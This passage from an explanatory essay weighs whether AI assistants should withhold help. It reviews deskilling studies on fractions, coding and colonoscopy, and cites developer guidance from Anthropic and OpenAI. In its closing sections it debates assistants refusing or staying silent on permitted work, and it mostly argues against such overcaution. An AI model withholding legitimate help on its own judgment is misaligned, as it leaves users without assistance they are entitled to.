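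Finally, companies that earn money from use have little reason to build an assistant that stays silent, particularly if users can switch to a competitor that always answers. They do have some reason to hold back, because unwanted suggestions cost money to generate and annoy customers, and GitHub added a minimal filter to Copilot. But this incentive only covers harm that customers notice, and the developers in METR's first trial didn't notice that AI was slowing them down.

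### When people later work without the AI

The losses discussed so far occur while people have AI help. People can also do worse alone afterwards than if they had never had help. This later loss is distinct from negative complementarity, because the same assistant could improve someone's decisions today while weakening their unaided skill. It is a reason for assistants to help less, but it also makes holding back riskier, because the person left to decide alone has become less able to do so.

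Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. Some could use GPT-5 on the first set of problems and the rest worked without it. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. It then disappeared, and everyone solved three more problems alone:

| Task | People analysed | Solved alone after AI help | Solved alone without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
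| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach 3 by copying its answers. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, leaving more weak students in the AI group. The second experiment avoided this problem by basing exclusions on a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

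People who had used AI also skipped more problems, although the difference was not significant in the second experiment. In that experiment, those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76% and the group without AI solved 77%. The AI users chose how to use it, so the comparison doesn't prove that hints are safe.

These effects appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes, but Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and don't know whether the effects last. Pay didn't depend on right answers, so some people may have tried less hard once the assistant was gone.

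In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write all the code. This half did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and in a quiz afterwards, without AI, they scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to catch an assistant's mistakes.

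Four developers who had the assistant write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the average without AI. These groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach. Anthropic also cautions in its summary of the trial that a quiz taken minutes after the coding may not predict long-term skill.

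Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested whether experienced doctors got worse at colonoscopy without AI after their centres introduced it. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that marks growths. Zhou reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

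The patients in the two periods differed, and other changes could have contributed. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), sees several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone. This study was the only direct evidence of lost clinical skill that Sánchez found when he reviewed the literature.

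A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before they had the AI software, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after it was removed. Among the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points.

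Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other examinations. If that explains the difference, switching between help and no help could be worse for unaided skill than giving up the help altogether. That would be a reason against assistants that hold back on some cases, although neither team tested such an assistant.

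### What developers say about reliance

Anthropic wants its models to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in a user's genuine interest. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can provide it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills.

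The same document warns against paternalism and says unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". Anthropic considers the risks of excessive caution as real as those of harmful help. So Claude has a reason to offer a student hints, but not to withhold answers from everyone to protect their skills. The test of reflection could also apply to accuracy, since someone who wants the right diagnosis would probably not endorse help that makes a wrong one more likely. But users can only endorse or reject an effect they know about, and they often don't notice when help makes them less accurate.

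OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as defining how the company wants its models to act, including how they should respect users' freedom. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate shows how far short of such an aim a model's behaviour can still fall.

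### Whether there should be a general duty to hold back

The best argument for a duty to hold back is that people can't protect themselves from a harm they don't notice. When advice makes a doctor's decision worse, the doctor may feel that the advice helped, and the patient never agreed to the risk.

The best argument against holding back is that assistants usually can't predict the harm well enough. In the pooled experiments, people did better with AI help than alone, so an assistant that withdraws on weak evidence will often take away help that works. Users can complain about a bad answer, but they never learn about a good one that the assistant withheld. They may also ask another AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

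For general-purpose assistants, the argument against a duty to hold back is stronger. A company can't responsibly require its chatbot to act on estimates of how well a stranger would do without help, because the chatbot has no good way to make them. The case for requiring the assistant to admit when it doesn't know is better, because the assistant only has to recognise its own likely errors. It should still offer whatever partial information it has, and developers should measure how many right answers are lost because of the added caution.

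Assistants can also help differently when users want to learn. Claude Code's Learning mode and ChatGPT's Study Mode, for example, aim to build understanding. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse without it, while a version designed to guide them partly reduced the harm. Yet Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will solve the problem, because users will always be tempted to get a complete answer instead.

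A stricter duty makes more sense in a hospital or another workplace that records both its staff's unaided answers and the AI's. The employer can use those records to find which kinds of cases advice makes staff less accurate on, tell staff when the assistant will stay silent, and let them see its answer if they ask. Before adopting this arrangement, the employer should compare it with the same assistant advising on every case. It should then keep checking how well staff do on the cases they now decide alone.
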